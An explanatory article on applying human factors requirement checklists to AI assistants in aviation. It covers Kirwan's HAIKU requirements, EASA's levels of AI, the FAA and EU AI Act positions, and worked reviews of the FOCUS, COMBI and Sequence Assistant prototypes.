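# Human factors checklists for human-AI teams in safety-critical transport: how to use them and what they can show

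## AI teammates in transport and the terms used to judge them

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, procedures and one another, and of how to design equipment that suits them. Over about seventy years, researchers in the field have moved from studying the layout of cockpit instruments to studying automation that does exactly what a programmer specified. Engineers are now building AI assistants, whose behaviour comes from training data, for pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and ship crews. Specialists use the term human-AI teaming when a person and an AI system share tasks toward a common goal and the AI can suggest or take actions.

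An AI assistant for a cockpit or control tower may score well on its test data, but someone must still decide whether people can work with it safely. That depends on things the test data leave out, such as whether a busy controller would notice a bad suggestion, or how a pilot would cope if the assistant failed halfway through an emergency.

One way to reach the decision is to use a requirement checklist, a structured list of human factors questions. Reviewers answer each question with a verdict and a written justification. Barry Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) presents the fullest published example, a set of 165 requirements from HAIKU, an EU-funded research project.

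A human factors checklist guides the review of a design long before any flight, whereas a crew reads a cockpit checklist aloud, item by item, to confirm that the aircraft is ready for the next phase of a particular flight. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024), a designer, an operational user, an AI developer and a human factors practitioner review the design together, discussing questions such as whether the AI's urgent messages catch the user's attention without startling them. If they find that the alerts startle people, the designers may have to rebuild part of the interface, whereas a crew that finds a switch in the wrong position can just move it.

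### Three prototypes from HAIKU

HAIKU explores six uses of AI in aviation, and in three of them a person and an AI system work closely together. All three are research prototypes that licensed pilots or controllers have tried in simulations.

FOCUS (Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations) helps a pilot who is flying alone to recover from being startled. A lightning strike or another sudden event can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, which specialists call the startle response. FOCUS detects startle with a trained model that analyses signals such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. An eye tracker registers where the pilot is looking, and the software compares this with where the emergency procedure and the state of the aircraft require the pilot to look. FOCUS highlights the relevant part of the display, such as the vertical speed, only if the two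 differ. The pilot flies the aircraft throughout and can cancel the support at any time. Kirwan reports that FOCUS helped startled airline pilots to regain awareness and control quickly in two rounds of simulation, but he gives only this general result, without figures.

COMBI helps a two-pilot crew choose another airport when they can reach neither their destination nor their planned alternate, for example because of a large thunderstorm. Making this choice can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes, because they must weigh remaining fuel, runway characteristics, the airline's maintenance contracts and the passengers' onward journeys. COMBI proposes up to three airports in less than a minute. The crew can accept one, question the selection against various parameters, or find an airport themselves.

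The Sequence Assistant, used in the control tower of a single-runway airport, computes the order in which aircraft should land and take off with a neural network. It displays that order as numbers on the electronic strips that represent each flight on the controller's screen. In an example from Kirwan and colleagues, a Ryanair flight is due to land, then a KLM flight to take off, then a British Airways flight to land. The British Airways aircraft approaches faster than expected, leaving too small a gap for the KLM departure. The Sequence Assistant moves the British Airways flight up to second place, marks the change with an arrow, and can display the reason if the controller wants it. If the controller does nothing, the change takes effect after a short time, according to Kirwan's 2025 account.

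### EASA's levels of AI

Reviewers of these prototypes need a way to state how much each one does on its own. In European aviation, they usually refer to the scale that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning.

| Level | EASA's name | What the AI system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
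| 1B | Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Takes directed decisions and implements actions automatically | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Takes decisions and implements actions under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Takes decisions and implements actions; a person can step in for safety | Limited, upon alerting |
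| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Takes decisions and implements actions with no person involved | Not applicable |

Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval. "Directed" means the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. "Supervised" means the person can still intervene in every action, but the AI system makes some decisions relatively independently.

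The step from 2A to 2B matters most for human-AI teaming. In cooperation (2A), the AI system helps the person reach their own goal, and the designers fix in advance who does what. In collaboration (2B), the person and the AI system work towards a shared goal, maintain a shared understanding of the situation and can redistribute tasks as they go. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI system manages speed, including the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. They might divide the work differently at another moment. Collaboration requires communication, whereas informative feedback can be enough for cooperation. Kirwan sees the threshold between 2A and 2B as the point where AI may stop being "just more automation", since no civil aviation system today negotiates with its crew or changes priorities on its own initiative.

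A system's AI level is the highest one its capabilities qualify it for, and that level stays the same throughout operation.

The scale began as guidance, not law, and is still changing. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes that proposal as covering Levels 1 and 2, with a second planned for 2026 to adapt the framework to each aviation domain. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, which extends the guidance to Level 3. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA also lists a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. When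 an evaluation cites "Level 2A", it is worth checking which edition the designers used.

### Why the Sequence Assistant counts as 2A

Kirwan rates the Sequence Assistant 2A, a level at which the person is supposed to keep full authority. The rating seems odd at first because the controller's silence counts as consent. Kirwan explains briefly that the AI gives advice and implements the change if the controller does not respond.

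EASA's wording supports Kirwan's classification of the Sequence Assistant as 2A. At that level, the person's full authority depends on being able to check and intervene, and does not require approving each action. In one of EASA's examples, the AI system continues an automatic landing unless the pilot decides to go around. The Sequence Assistant also lacks most of what would make it 2B. As Kirwan describes it, it has one job, the controller has the others, and the two do not renegotiate that division during busy periods.

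I̶t still leaves room for doubt.

A change may go through because the controller was talking to another aircraft and never saw it, which would not ordinarily count as approval. The controllers in HAIKU expected to use the Sequence Assistant mainly when workload was high, which is when silence is hardest to interpret. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so a sceptical reviewer could ask the designers to justify 2A. The reviewer should also ask which version of the design the rating covers, because the 2024 account by Kirwan and colleagues describes sequence suggestions but does not mention automatic implementation.

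Thomas Sheridan's older scale of ten levels of automation, which Kirwan reproduces, separates a computer that acts if the human approves (level five) from one that gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts (level six). EASA's 2A category can include both, so two tower assistants could carry the same rating even though only one needs human approval to act.

COMBI is harder to classify. Kirwan rates it 2A/2B because the crew can negotiate with it to some degree. But EASA assigns level 1B to a system that offers a shortlist and leaves both the choice and the action to the user. If COMBI does meet the test for 2B, the highest-level rule makes it 2B, not 2A/2B. The levels help reviewers decide how much scrutiny a system needs, but reviewers have to read the justification too.

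### Five terms for judging the work

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a tower controller has situation awareness when they know that a British Airways flight is approaching fast, that the gap for a KLM departure has gone, and that the landing will now come first. A controller working with an AI assistant also has to keep track of what the assistant is doing. EASA often writes of "shared" situation awareness, but notes that it uses the phrase for ease of reading and that an AI system has only a situation representation.

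Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to what that person can handle. Both too much and too little can be a problem. Kirwan expects human-AI teaming to bring longer quiet periods broken by intense ones, especially if the AI suddenly stops working and the person has to take back all its tasks at once.

Operational explainability is the AI's ability to give its reasons in terms the operator can use during the task. A developer may want to trace an output back through the network and its training data, but a controller with an aircraft on final approach needs to know immediately that the take-off gap is too short. EASA's definition therefore calls for information that is understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right level of detail and the right timing.

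Calibrated trust means relying on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, so more trust is not always better. A crew that accepts every airport COMBI proposes may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it against other evidence. If the crew instead ignores every proposal, it loses the minutes COMBI could have saved.

A person overrides an AI by rejecting, reversing or replacing its decision or action. The crew override COMBI when they divert to an airport that is not on its list, and the tower controller overrides the AI by vetoing a new sequence before it takes effect. EASA expects the person to be able to override a Level 2 system at any time. This requires a button, but the person must also notice the problem in time to act.

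### The dispute over "teammate"

Researchers who call an AI system a teammate usually mean something more specific than a helpful machine. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote an earlier literature review's definition, which includes complementary capabilities, interdependent work toward a common goal, roles that adapt, shared intentions and trust. They doubt that anyone could use this definition to tell a teammate from a tool. It is unclear, for instance, what sharing a goal with an AI would involve, or how a researcher would measure it.

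Their review of the experiments supports this. Of the 252 papers they read, they excluded 111 that used "human-AI teaming" only to refer to the performance of a system containing humans and AI, without describing the set-up further. They sorted the final 53 papers into five types of team, according to features such as who leads, how members communicate and how much each depends on the others. One experiment had a person and an AI use facial recognition to admit staff to a building; another had two people and an AI fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli conclude that findings may not transfer between such different teams. An experiment on "human-AI teams" is therefore weak evidence about the Sequence Assistant unless the people and AI in the experiment divided their work in a similar way.

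The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to calling AI a teammate. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* includes "Avoid Personification" among seven guiding principles, and the agency gives two main reasons. First, as automation takes over work that people used to do, responsibility for that work moves to the system's designer, and talk of an AI colleague can make it seem that the AI is partly responsible. Second, pilots need to understand how their automation malfunctions, and an AI system does not malfunction the way a person does. A pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may expect it to make human mistakes, or may try to reason with it.

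The FAA therefore holds that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, the training and practice that help flight crews work well together. The FAA also avoids referring to trust in AI in its roadmap. EASA, by contrast, illustrates Level 2B with a "virtual co-pilot" that talks with the human pilot in natural language.

EASA and the FAA differ more in wording than in substance, and neither makes the AI accountable. EASA keeps the end user accountable for operations at Level 2, while the FAA holds the designer and maintainer accountable for the AI unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere. Kirwan, who uses "teaming" in his title, agrees with the FAA that aviation should not personify AI, but leaves open whether treating an AI system as a team member improves performance. He cites an experiment in which passing an AI off as a human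 brought no overall improvement and made people less willing to accept its solutions. That is a good reason not to disguise an AI, but it does not test the FAA's concern that pilots may expect an AI to behave like a colleague even when they know it is software.

A reviewer can accept the FAA's point and still use the checklist. Kirwan himself suggests that "context awareness" may suit an AI system better than "situation awareness", because it directs attention to the inputs and data behind the system's response. It is hard to show with evidence whether a pilot and an AI "understand each other", but reviewers can test in a simulator whether the pilot can tell which data the system is using, what it will do next and how it is likely to fail.

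## Choosing a set of requirements

A design team can usually start from Kirwan's human factors checklist for an AI assistant instead of writing its own. European aviation also has older standards for cockpits and control towers, newer guidance from EASA, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. These documents overlap a good deal, but some are law, some are proposals and some are only advice. The team has to pick a base list, compare it with the requirements its regulator will apply, and keep only the questions that suit the system.

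### How Kirwan built the set

Kirwan developed the requirements in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* in four steps. He first limited the scope to machine learning systems that assist pilots or controllers, at EASA's levels 1A to 3A. Next he reviewed the history of human factors research for ideas that would matter once automation learns its behaviour from data. He then turned those ideas into questions that a design team could answer with evidence, using the HAIKU prototypes to keep them practical. Finally, he tried the questions on the prototypes.

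For example, Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including stepping in when the automation fails. Kirwan turns this observation into the question of whether a person would have enough information to take over safely if the AI unexpectedly handed back control.

Kirwan also asks whether there are enough non-AI displays for a person to verify the true state of the system. He argues that an AI's explanation of what it did will probably only ever be approximate, so pilots also need a picture of the aircraft's safety that no AI has filtered. The question goes back to Jens Rasmussen, who studied how operators reason from their understanding of a system when no rule fits the situation. Designers in the nuclear industry supported this kind of reasoning with displays of a few critical safety functions.

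Kirwan also used newer work on human-AI teams, particularly HACO, a taxonomy of human-AI collaboration with six tenets: context awareness, goal awareness, effective communication, proactiveness, predictability and observability. These are useful headings, but a designer can't tell from the word "predictability" what to check. Kirwan asks, more specifically, whether the person has a mental model of how the AI performs each task.

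HACO allows for "sliding autonomy", in which the person or the system adjusts how much the AI does from moment to moment, whereas EASA's scale gives each system one fixed level. The tower controllers in HAIKU described something close to this when they said they expected to use the Sequence Assistant mainly when busy. A checklist for that prototype therefore needs questions about when the AI's role changes and who changes it, whatever its EASA level. Kirwan includes several such questions.

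Kirwan kept some older, ordinary requirements in the set, such as avoiding clutter on displays, because designers can lay out an AI's display badly too. He acknowledges that his reading of the research is somewhat subjective. It reflects his four decades of work in aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals, and another specialist would probably have made a few different choices. Whether the set covers enough to support a claim of safety is a separate question.

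### The eight areas

| Area | Sub-areas, with number of requirements | Total | Sample question, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | No subdivision | 5 | Do end users take part in hazard identification? |
| Roles and responsibilities | Oversight by people (10); how much each side does on its own (7); how they divide the tasks (13) | 30 | Can the human reject a task? |
| Sense-making | Shared situation awareness (12); trustworthy information (12); explainability (13); abnormal events, degraded modes and emergencies (7) | 44 | Can the human query a decision? |
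| Communication | Human-AI dialogue (10); speech and gestures (11) | 21 | Does the user know the limits of the AI's language abilities? |
| Teamworking | No subdivision | 11 | Are there enough skilled crew to recover if the AI fails? |
| Errors and failure management | No subdivision | 13 | Are logs available after a failure? |
| Competencies and training | New competencies (9); new training needs (9) | 18 | None printed |
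| Organisational readiness | Staffing (8); user acceptance (9); ethics and wellbeing (8) | 25 | None printed |

Sense-making is the largest area. Kirwan considered calling it situation awareness, but wanted a term that also covered why something is happening and why the AI assesses it as it does. One question is "Does the AI build its own situation representation?" Another is whether the user can see the data the AI ignored, such as outliers, as well as the data it used. The second could matter a great deal to a COMBI crew wondering why the nearest airport is missing from the list.

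The questions on roles and responsibilities are based on the view that only people can be responsible for an outcome, because an AI system is computer code. A typical question is "If human-AI negotiation is possible, does the human make the final call?" In the same area, Kirwan also asks whether the AI can detect poor decisions by the user and offer alternatives, and whether the user still finds their remaining work meaningful.

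The five questions on human-centred design apply from the first sketch onwards. They concern how the team works, such as whether pilots or controllers help with the hazard analysis. This analysis is a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. All three HAIKU teams involved pilots or controllers in it, and chose people who had already used the prototype in a simulator.

Teamworking has a thin research base. Its questions rely largely on existing knowledge and practice for now, and Kirwan thinks it may be the area in most urgent need of study. Good answers to them show that a design follows sensible practice, but researchers have yet to establish how well that practice carries over to an AI system.

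Some questions need expertise from outside human factors. For instance, under errors and failure management, Kirwan asks whether the AI is robust against unusual cases, biased data and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The team needs a data scientist, and probably a security specialist, to answer that.

Kirwan prints 43 questions in his main table, all from the first six areas. The HAIKU prototypes were not mature enough for the last two areas, which cover topics such as retraining, pay, staffing levels and union concerns. The article alone is therefore not enough to run the whole checklist.

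The article's numbers don't quite agree either. Kirwan gives the total as 165, of which 51 also appear in EASA's guidance, but his counts in the table add up to 167. A late merger of questions or a misprint could explain the difference. The project's final documents are the place to check. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the EU's index of HAIKU's results, lists a framework and design document built around a "checklist-driven set of guidelines", as well as reports on safety, human factors and security. The index doesn't give the number of requirements for any of them. HAIKU ended on 31 August 2025, according to TRIMIS's project page of the same name.

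A difference of two questions between lists will not change the verdict on a prototype, but it matters when someone reports that a system "met 90% of 165 requirements", because a reader cannot check the percentage without knowing which list the reviewers used. The simplest remedy is to attach the full list to the evaluation, with its date and version.

### What regulators already ask

EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes already include a human factors standard with regulatory force, CS 25.1302, which covers the cockpit controls and displays that the crew use. According to Kirwan's summary, the equipment must suit the people using it in normal, degraded and emergency conditions, and the accompanying guidance covers display design, alarms, workload and situation awareness. A manufacturer seeking to certify COMBI or FOCUS in a large aeroplane would have to address CS 25.1302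 whether or not its designers used Kirwan's list.

Air traffic control has no equivalent Europe-wide regulation, but designers can use the Human Performance Assessment Process from SESAR, the EU's research programme for modernising air traffic management. It breaks four areas (roles and responsibilities, the human-machine interface, teams and communication, and the transition to operations) into measurable requirements. The designer uses these to build a human factors "case" showing which requirements the system meets, which it does not meet and which do not apply.

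Kirwan's eight areas are partly based on SESAR's four. He added topics that the developers of an older process had little reason to cover, including AI autonomy, operational explainability, spoken dialogue with an AI, and "just culture", the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes. A tower team that has already completed a SESAR assessment could keep it and add Kirwan's questions on those topics, which would avoid much repeated work because both cover conventional display design.

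EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, is the closest regulatory counterpart to Kirwan's set. Its human factors chapter, about 35 of the paper's 283 pages, covers operational explainability, human-AI teaming, the style of interaction and interface, error management, and failure management. Kirwan wrote his original list before this edition came out and then worked to align the two.

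He says his set is longer because it covers roles and responsibilities, human agency, competencies and organisational readiness, which lie outside EASA's current focus. That may make the gap look larger than it is. Issue 02 has a section on competence outside its human factors chapter, and an annex adapts a general EU list of questions on trustworthy AI to aviation, starting with human agency and oversight. A team comparing the documents should look beyond the human factors chapter before concluding that EASA leaves a subject out.

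Issue 02 is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Manufacturers still have good reason to read it, because EASA can use it in a particular project, for example through a Certification Review Item (a document for handling a certification issue with an applicant).

EASA followed with Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). It was still a proposal when EASA (2026) presented it to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September. Teams working on a Level 1 or Level 2 assistant can reasonably start from Issue 02, but should check the final version of Issue 03, because EASA may also revise the guidance for those levels.

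NPA 2025-07, EASA's proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, is instead a step towards actual rules. EASA published it on 10 November 2025. *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes it as a generic framework, open for comment for three months. EASA's September summary of its recent work does not mention the follow-up proposal planned for 2026, so designers still lack the part that would specify which rules apply to a cockpit or tower team.

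The same summary does show what EASA wants to know about the human role. It suggests that authorities ask an applicant:

- how the design deals with alerts, explanations, override and training
- whether the role it gives the person is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations
- who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation

EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, because the person also needs a workable job and the training and information to do it. Kirwan's list covers the same concern with narrower questions. EASA asks whether the role is realistic in abnormal operations, while Kirwan has seven questions on emergencies and degraded modes, including whether the person can still tell what the AI is doing and why. EASA's broad question is better for an early conversation with a regulator, but Kirwan's questions are easier to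 turn into a simulator test.

Kirwan notes that the FAA's AI roadmap currently focuses more on safety assurance than on human factors, so it gives American teams principles, such as the warning against personifying AI, but no comparable list of requirements.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify as high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers. These laws include those for civil aviation, rail, motor vehicles and marine equipment (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026, *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*).

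The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) cites Article 14, on human oversight, as an example of a duty that deals directly with human factors. The article requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Someone who has worked through Kirwan's questions on oversight, explanation and failure will already have much of the relevant evidence.

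In aviation, Article 14 takes effect through aviation rules rather than directly as written. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that aviation rules on AI must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Stroeve and colleagues list the affected parts of the law as those on airworthiness, air traffic management and air navigation services, and unmanned aircraft. EASA then has to turn the requirements into aviation specifications. It presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Article 14.

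The designers of the Sequence Assistant would therefore expect to demonstrate human oversight through EASA's rules once those are complete. Until then, they could add a column to their checklist showing which answers are relevant to each part of Article 14. This would take a day or two at most and make the evidence easier to adapt later.

### Large language models

Kirwan limits his set of requirements partly on the grounds that EU law currently bars large language models from safety-critical systems because they sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. He cites a European Parliament web page from 2023, but the text of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not support this claim.

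The Act prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, but it does not generally ban language models from safety-critical systems. Stroeve and colleagues list requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A model that sometimes invented a runway length would have great difficulty meeting the accuracy requirement, but the designer could still try to show with evidence that the system meets it, and the answer could differ between uses.

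EASA also treats the subject as still open. Issue 02 includes generative AI that uses large language models in the scope of EASA's AI roadmap, but its guidance does not cover such AI yet. EASA also announced language models as a topic for its AI conference in September 2026.

Kirwan's decision to leave these models out still makes sense as a limit on his method. Stroeve and colleagues, including Kirwan, also exclude generative and adaptive AI from their framework. But a reviewer should not mark a language model "prohibited by the AI Act" and end the review there. A team building a language model also should not assume that Kirwan's list covers everything it needs, because he wrote the list for a different kind of system.

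### Cutting the list to fit

No project will need every requirement at every stage. Stroeve and colleagues recommend looking at all the objectives before deciding which ones apply. They base the decision on the level of automation, the type of AI, the aspects of performance under review and the maturity of the design. The team then keeps a list of the objectives it has set aside, because some may become relevant in a later round.

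The AI level is a sensible first filter. Questions about how a person and an AI renegotiate their tasks apply mainly at level 2B, and Kirwan expects systems below that level to need only simpler communication. But he warns that systems at 1B and 2A may still need to explain complex output, so a low level is not a reason to delete the questions on explanation.

The choice of requirements should also reflect safety impact. EASA argues that assurance effort should match both the risk and how much people rely on the system. It says that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people use the output unchecked in a safety-related activity. The same reasoning works for a checklist. If COMBI proposed an airport with too short a runway, the result could be very serious, but the crew might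 have time to look up the runway themselves. Reviewers should find out whether crews actually do this before asking for less evidence.

A function's safety impact usually affects how good the evidence should be more than which questions to ask. An expert's judgement may be enough to answer a question about timing for a minor function, but the reviewers should want simulator results if the function could put two aircraft on the same runway.

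The last filter is the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale of design maturity from basic concept (1) to operational use (9). Kirwan matches his areas to it roughly as follows:

| TRL | Main subjects to review |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Who is in charge; how people will interact with the AI; whether one person or a team will use it |
| 3–4 | Sense-making, communication and teamworking, using early prototypes and walk-throughs |
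| 5–6 | Realistic simulation with end users; errors and failures, both observed and conceivable |
| 7–9 | Training, competencies, staffing, user acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |
| In operation | Monitoring, especially in the first 6 to 12 months |

Kirwan regards TRLs 3 to 6 as the critical period because that is when designers decide how people and the AI will interact. If they leave human factors until later, they can change little except training, and he considers training people to cope with a badly designed system a poor strategy.

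His experience in HAIKU broadly supports this use of the scale. The FOCUS team, at TRL 4 to 5, could not answer many of the questions on training and organisational readiness. In a review of another HAIKU system, an airport application at TRL 7, questions on the same areas led to useful discussion of staffing and new competencies. These two cases come from a single project, and the systems also differed in their AI level, so they cannot show exactly where each cut-off should lie.

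The technology may also be more mature than the arrangements for the people using it. Stroeve and colleagues therefore pair the TRL with a human readiness level (HRL), a nine-step scale from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. At HRL 5, the developers have evaluated prototypes with people in simulations of part of the task. At HRL 6, they have matured the human side of the design and demonstrated it in a realistic simulation or the real environment. A neural network might reach TRL 6 on recorded traffic data when hardly any controllers have used it. It would then be safer to choose questions by the lower of the two levels and to treat the mismatch as a finding.

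Teams should discuss some subjects earlier than the scale suggests. Kirwan advises them to consider staffing from the start, even though it belongs to the last area, because a dispute over jobs can end a project.

When a team drops a question, it should write down the reason and the change that would bring the question back. For example, it could write "Not applicable because the assistant has no voice interface; ask again if the designers add one." A later reviewer can check that decision in a few seconds, which would not be possible with "Not applicable" alone.

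The phrasing of a question also helps a team decide whether to drop it. Some questions assume a feature, such as the one that begins "If natural language is used", and a team can drop these if the system lacks the feature. Others ask whether the system has a feature that people may need, such as a way to change the AI's parameters. If the system lacks that feature, the team must keep the question and answer no, because dropping it would hide a possible weakness.

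### An example: the Sequence Assistant

The Sequence Assistant is a good prototype for trying these filters. Kirwan rates it 2A, and Stroeve and colleagues put it at TRL 5 to 6. A wrong sequence could contribute to a conflict on the runway, so the assistant's safety impact is potentially high. The decisions below are an illustration based on Kirwan's description of the prototype, not the HAIKU team's own record.

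| Requirement | Decision | Reason | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the human reject a task under AI control? | Keep | A change takes effect if the controller does nothing | At every stage |
| Does the information arrive in time for the human to weigh it? | Keep | The controller has only a short time to respond | At every stage |
| Can the human change the AI's parameters? | Keep | The controller cannot, which may be acceptable but needs a reason | If the design changes |
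| If negotiation is possible, does the human make the final call? | Drop | The assistant does not negotiate | If the rating rises to 2B |
| Speech and gestures | Drop | The controller reads the sequence on a screen | If the designers add voice |
| Does the user know which of their bodily signals the AI monitors? | Drop | The assistant works from traffic data | If it begins to adapt to the controller's workload |
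| Staffing | Ask in outline | The HAIKU team expected no effect on staffing, which is worth checking with the tower's managers | TRL 7 |
| New training needs | Defer | The design may still change | TRL 7 |

Kirwan's printed counts give 124 requirements in the first six areas and 43 in the last two. If the team brings the eight staffing questions forward and drops the eleven on speech and gestures, about 120 remain. The filters mainly remove questions that the team could not have answered, and most of the work remains.

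The same filters would give a different list for FOCUS. The question about bodily signals would be among the most important, because FOCUS relies on them to detect startle. Kirwan points out that pilots may worry about such recordings, which could bear on their medical fitness to fly.

The entry on negotiation is the least certain in the table because it depends on the 2A rating, which was already open to question. Stroeve and colleagues, who match EASA's levels to SESAR's, say that at 2A the operator validates the proposed solution or comes up with a different one, whereas at 2B the operator overrides solutions that seem inappropriate. The controller's veto looks closer to 2B, which is another reason to doubt the 2A rating.

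A higher rating would also change what counts as a good answer. The HAIKU team answered yes when asked whether the controller can see the AI's representation of the situation, although the Sequence Assistant displays only its output and a single line of explanation. That may well be enough at 2A, but it would be much harder to defend at 2B, where EASA starts to expect the person and the AI to share situation awareness. While the rating is in doubt, the reviewers should keep the 2B questions, and the designers would do well to ask the regulator about it before the next round of simulations.

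## Running the review and recording the answers

Once a team has cut the checklist to fit its system, it has to answer the remaining questions. Air traffic specialists had a procedure for this kind of review well before anyone applied it to AI. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, published it as guidance in *Support Material for Human Factors Case application* (2011). The procedure has five stages, from scoping and fact-finding to monitoring, and a review of an AI assistant can follow much the same order.

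### The procedure

1. State the system's function and operating limits on a single page. For the Sequence Assistant, the page would explain that it orders arrivals and departures on one runway, that its predictions rest on tens of thousands of past landings, that the airport is Alicante, and which version of the design is under review. The COMBI team, dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, define the system as the pilots and the assistant together. This is a good model to copy, because most of the questions are about how the two work together.

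2. Assemble the reviewers. Start with the four roles that Kirwan and colleagues use: designer, operator, AI developer and human factors practitioner. The human factors practitioner leads, and the operator should already have used the system in a simulation or mock-up. A safety specialist should join them, since many answers will feed the hazard analysis. It also helps to invite an operator who had no part in the design and has no reason to defend it.

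3. Walk through the task before opening the checklist. Kirwan and colleagues draw an operations sequence diagram, which sets out what the person and the AI each do at every step. They combined it with SHELL, a model of how procedures, equipment, surroundings and people affect one another. This turned up situations that a list of general questions could easily miss. For example, flying-school aircraft may appear unannounced, with no electronic strip, and the controller then has to fit them into the sequence by hand. Another controller might take over the position just as the sequence is changing, so the team suggested adding a short briefing on the assistant to the handover checklist.

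4. Gather the evidence before the meeting. A HAIKU review typically took a full day. If a team put all 165 questions to a prototype in eight hours, it would have just under three minutes for each, which is enough to discuss a simulator result but not to go and find it.

5. For each question, write the justification first and then choose the verdict that fits it. Teams that start with the verdict tend to write a justification that defends it.

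6. Give every unresolved item an action, a named owner and a deadline.

7. Set a date to reopen the answers. The next simulation is usually the natural moment, and any change to the AI model or the display should also trigger a fresh look.

The HAIKU teams used four verdicts: yes, no, not applicable and to be decided. The published papers do not define them closely, so a team should agree on definitions before it starts. These would work for most projects:

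| Verdict | When to use it | What to write beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Evidence shows that this version meets the requirement in its intended use | The evidence, who supplied it and when |
| No | The requirement applies and the design does not meet it | A design change, or a reason to accept the gap |
| Not applicable | The system lacks the feature or situation in question | The reason, and what would bring the question back |
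| To be decided | The team has no evidence yet, or only opinions | The test that would settle it, and its date |

Reviewers should avoid mixed verdicts. Kirwan and colleagues printed ten answers from their 2024 review of the Sequence Assistant, and three of them are "Y/N". In two of those, the team had not yet run the test, so "to be decided" would have been clearer.

The printed answers also have no column for an action, an owner or a date. One of the 2024 questions was whether the AI makes it clear to the controller that an alerting situation is over. The team answered yes, because arrows on the electronic strip mark the change of sequence, but added that some participants had missed the arrows in the first simulation and that the arrows might need to be more visible. The printed record does not show who had to fix them, or by when.

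### What the HAIKU reviews produced

Kirwan ran the reviews of FOCUS, COMBI and the Sequence Assistant with their design teams between December 2023 and January 2025. The FOCUS review raised 27 issues, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. Each was either a possible design change or something to test in the second round of simulations.

Kirwan lists eight refinements that followed. Two affected what the pilot sees and hears: how the display shows whether FOCUS is on or off, and spoken guidance to back up the highlighting. Two more changed the evaluation instead of the prototype. The team added measures of workload and used HAZOP, a form of hazard analysis, to identify possible failures and ways to recover from them.

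The other four were subjects for further thought:

- how the pilot could keep a strategic overview during the emergency
- whether pilots would trust the AI
- whether to adapt FOCUS to individual pilots
- whether its signals could interfere with other alerts

The point about alerts may have justified the day's review on its own, since a pilot whose aircraft has just been struck by lightning could already have several alarms to deal with. The review gave the designers plenty to discuss, but Kirwan does not say how many of the 27 issues led to a change or how serious each one was, so the count can't show how much FOCUS improved.

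The discussion was most useful on roles and sense-making for COMBI, and on errors, failures and the details of the interaction for the Sequence Assistant.

The project also assessed prototypes under a broader framework that covered safety, security, human factors and liability. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, by February 2024 it had assessed FOCUS and an airport assistant that monitors the risk of infectious diseases spreading indoors.

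Kirwan intended to try the requirements on one more HAIKU prototype, a system for managing drones and air taxis. It was at a very early stage of design and at EASA level 3A, so it would have been a harder test of whether the questions work for any system. He expected HAIKU's final documentation to include all the results by the end of 2025. CORDIS lists a report on the second round of validation and another on how the safety, human factors and security approach performed in case studies. The entries describe what the reports cover but don't give findings. Anyone relying on the HAIKU reviews should ask for both reports, because the 2025 article contains only a sample of the answers.

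Stroeve and colleagues later assessed the Sequence Assistant, in 2026, to illustrate a seven-step framework that covers ten areas of performance, including human factors, liability and environmental sustainability. They rate each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. Their framework is much broader than Kirwan's checklist, so it is better to treat it as a related method than as a repeat of his review.

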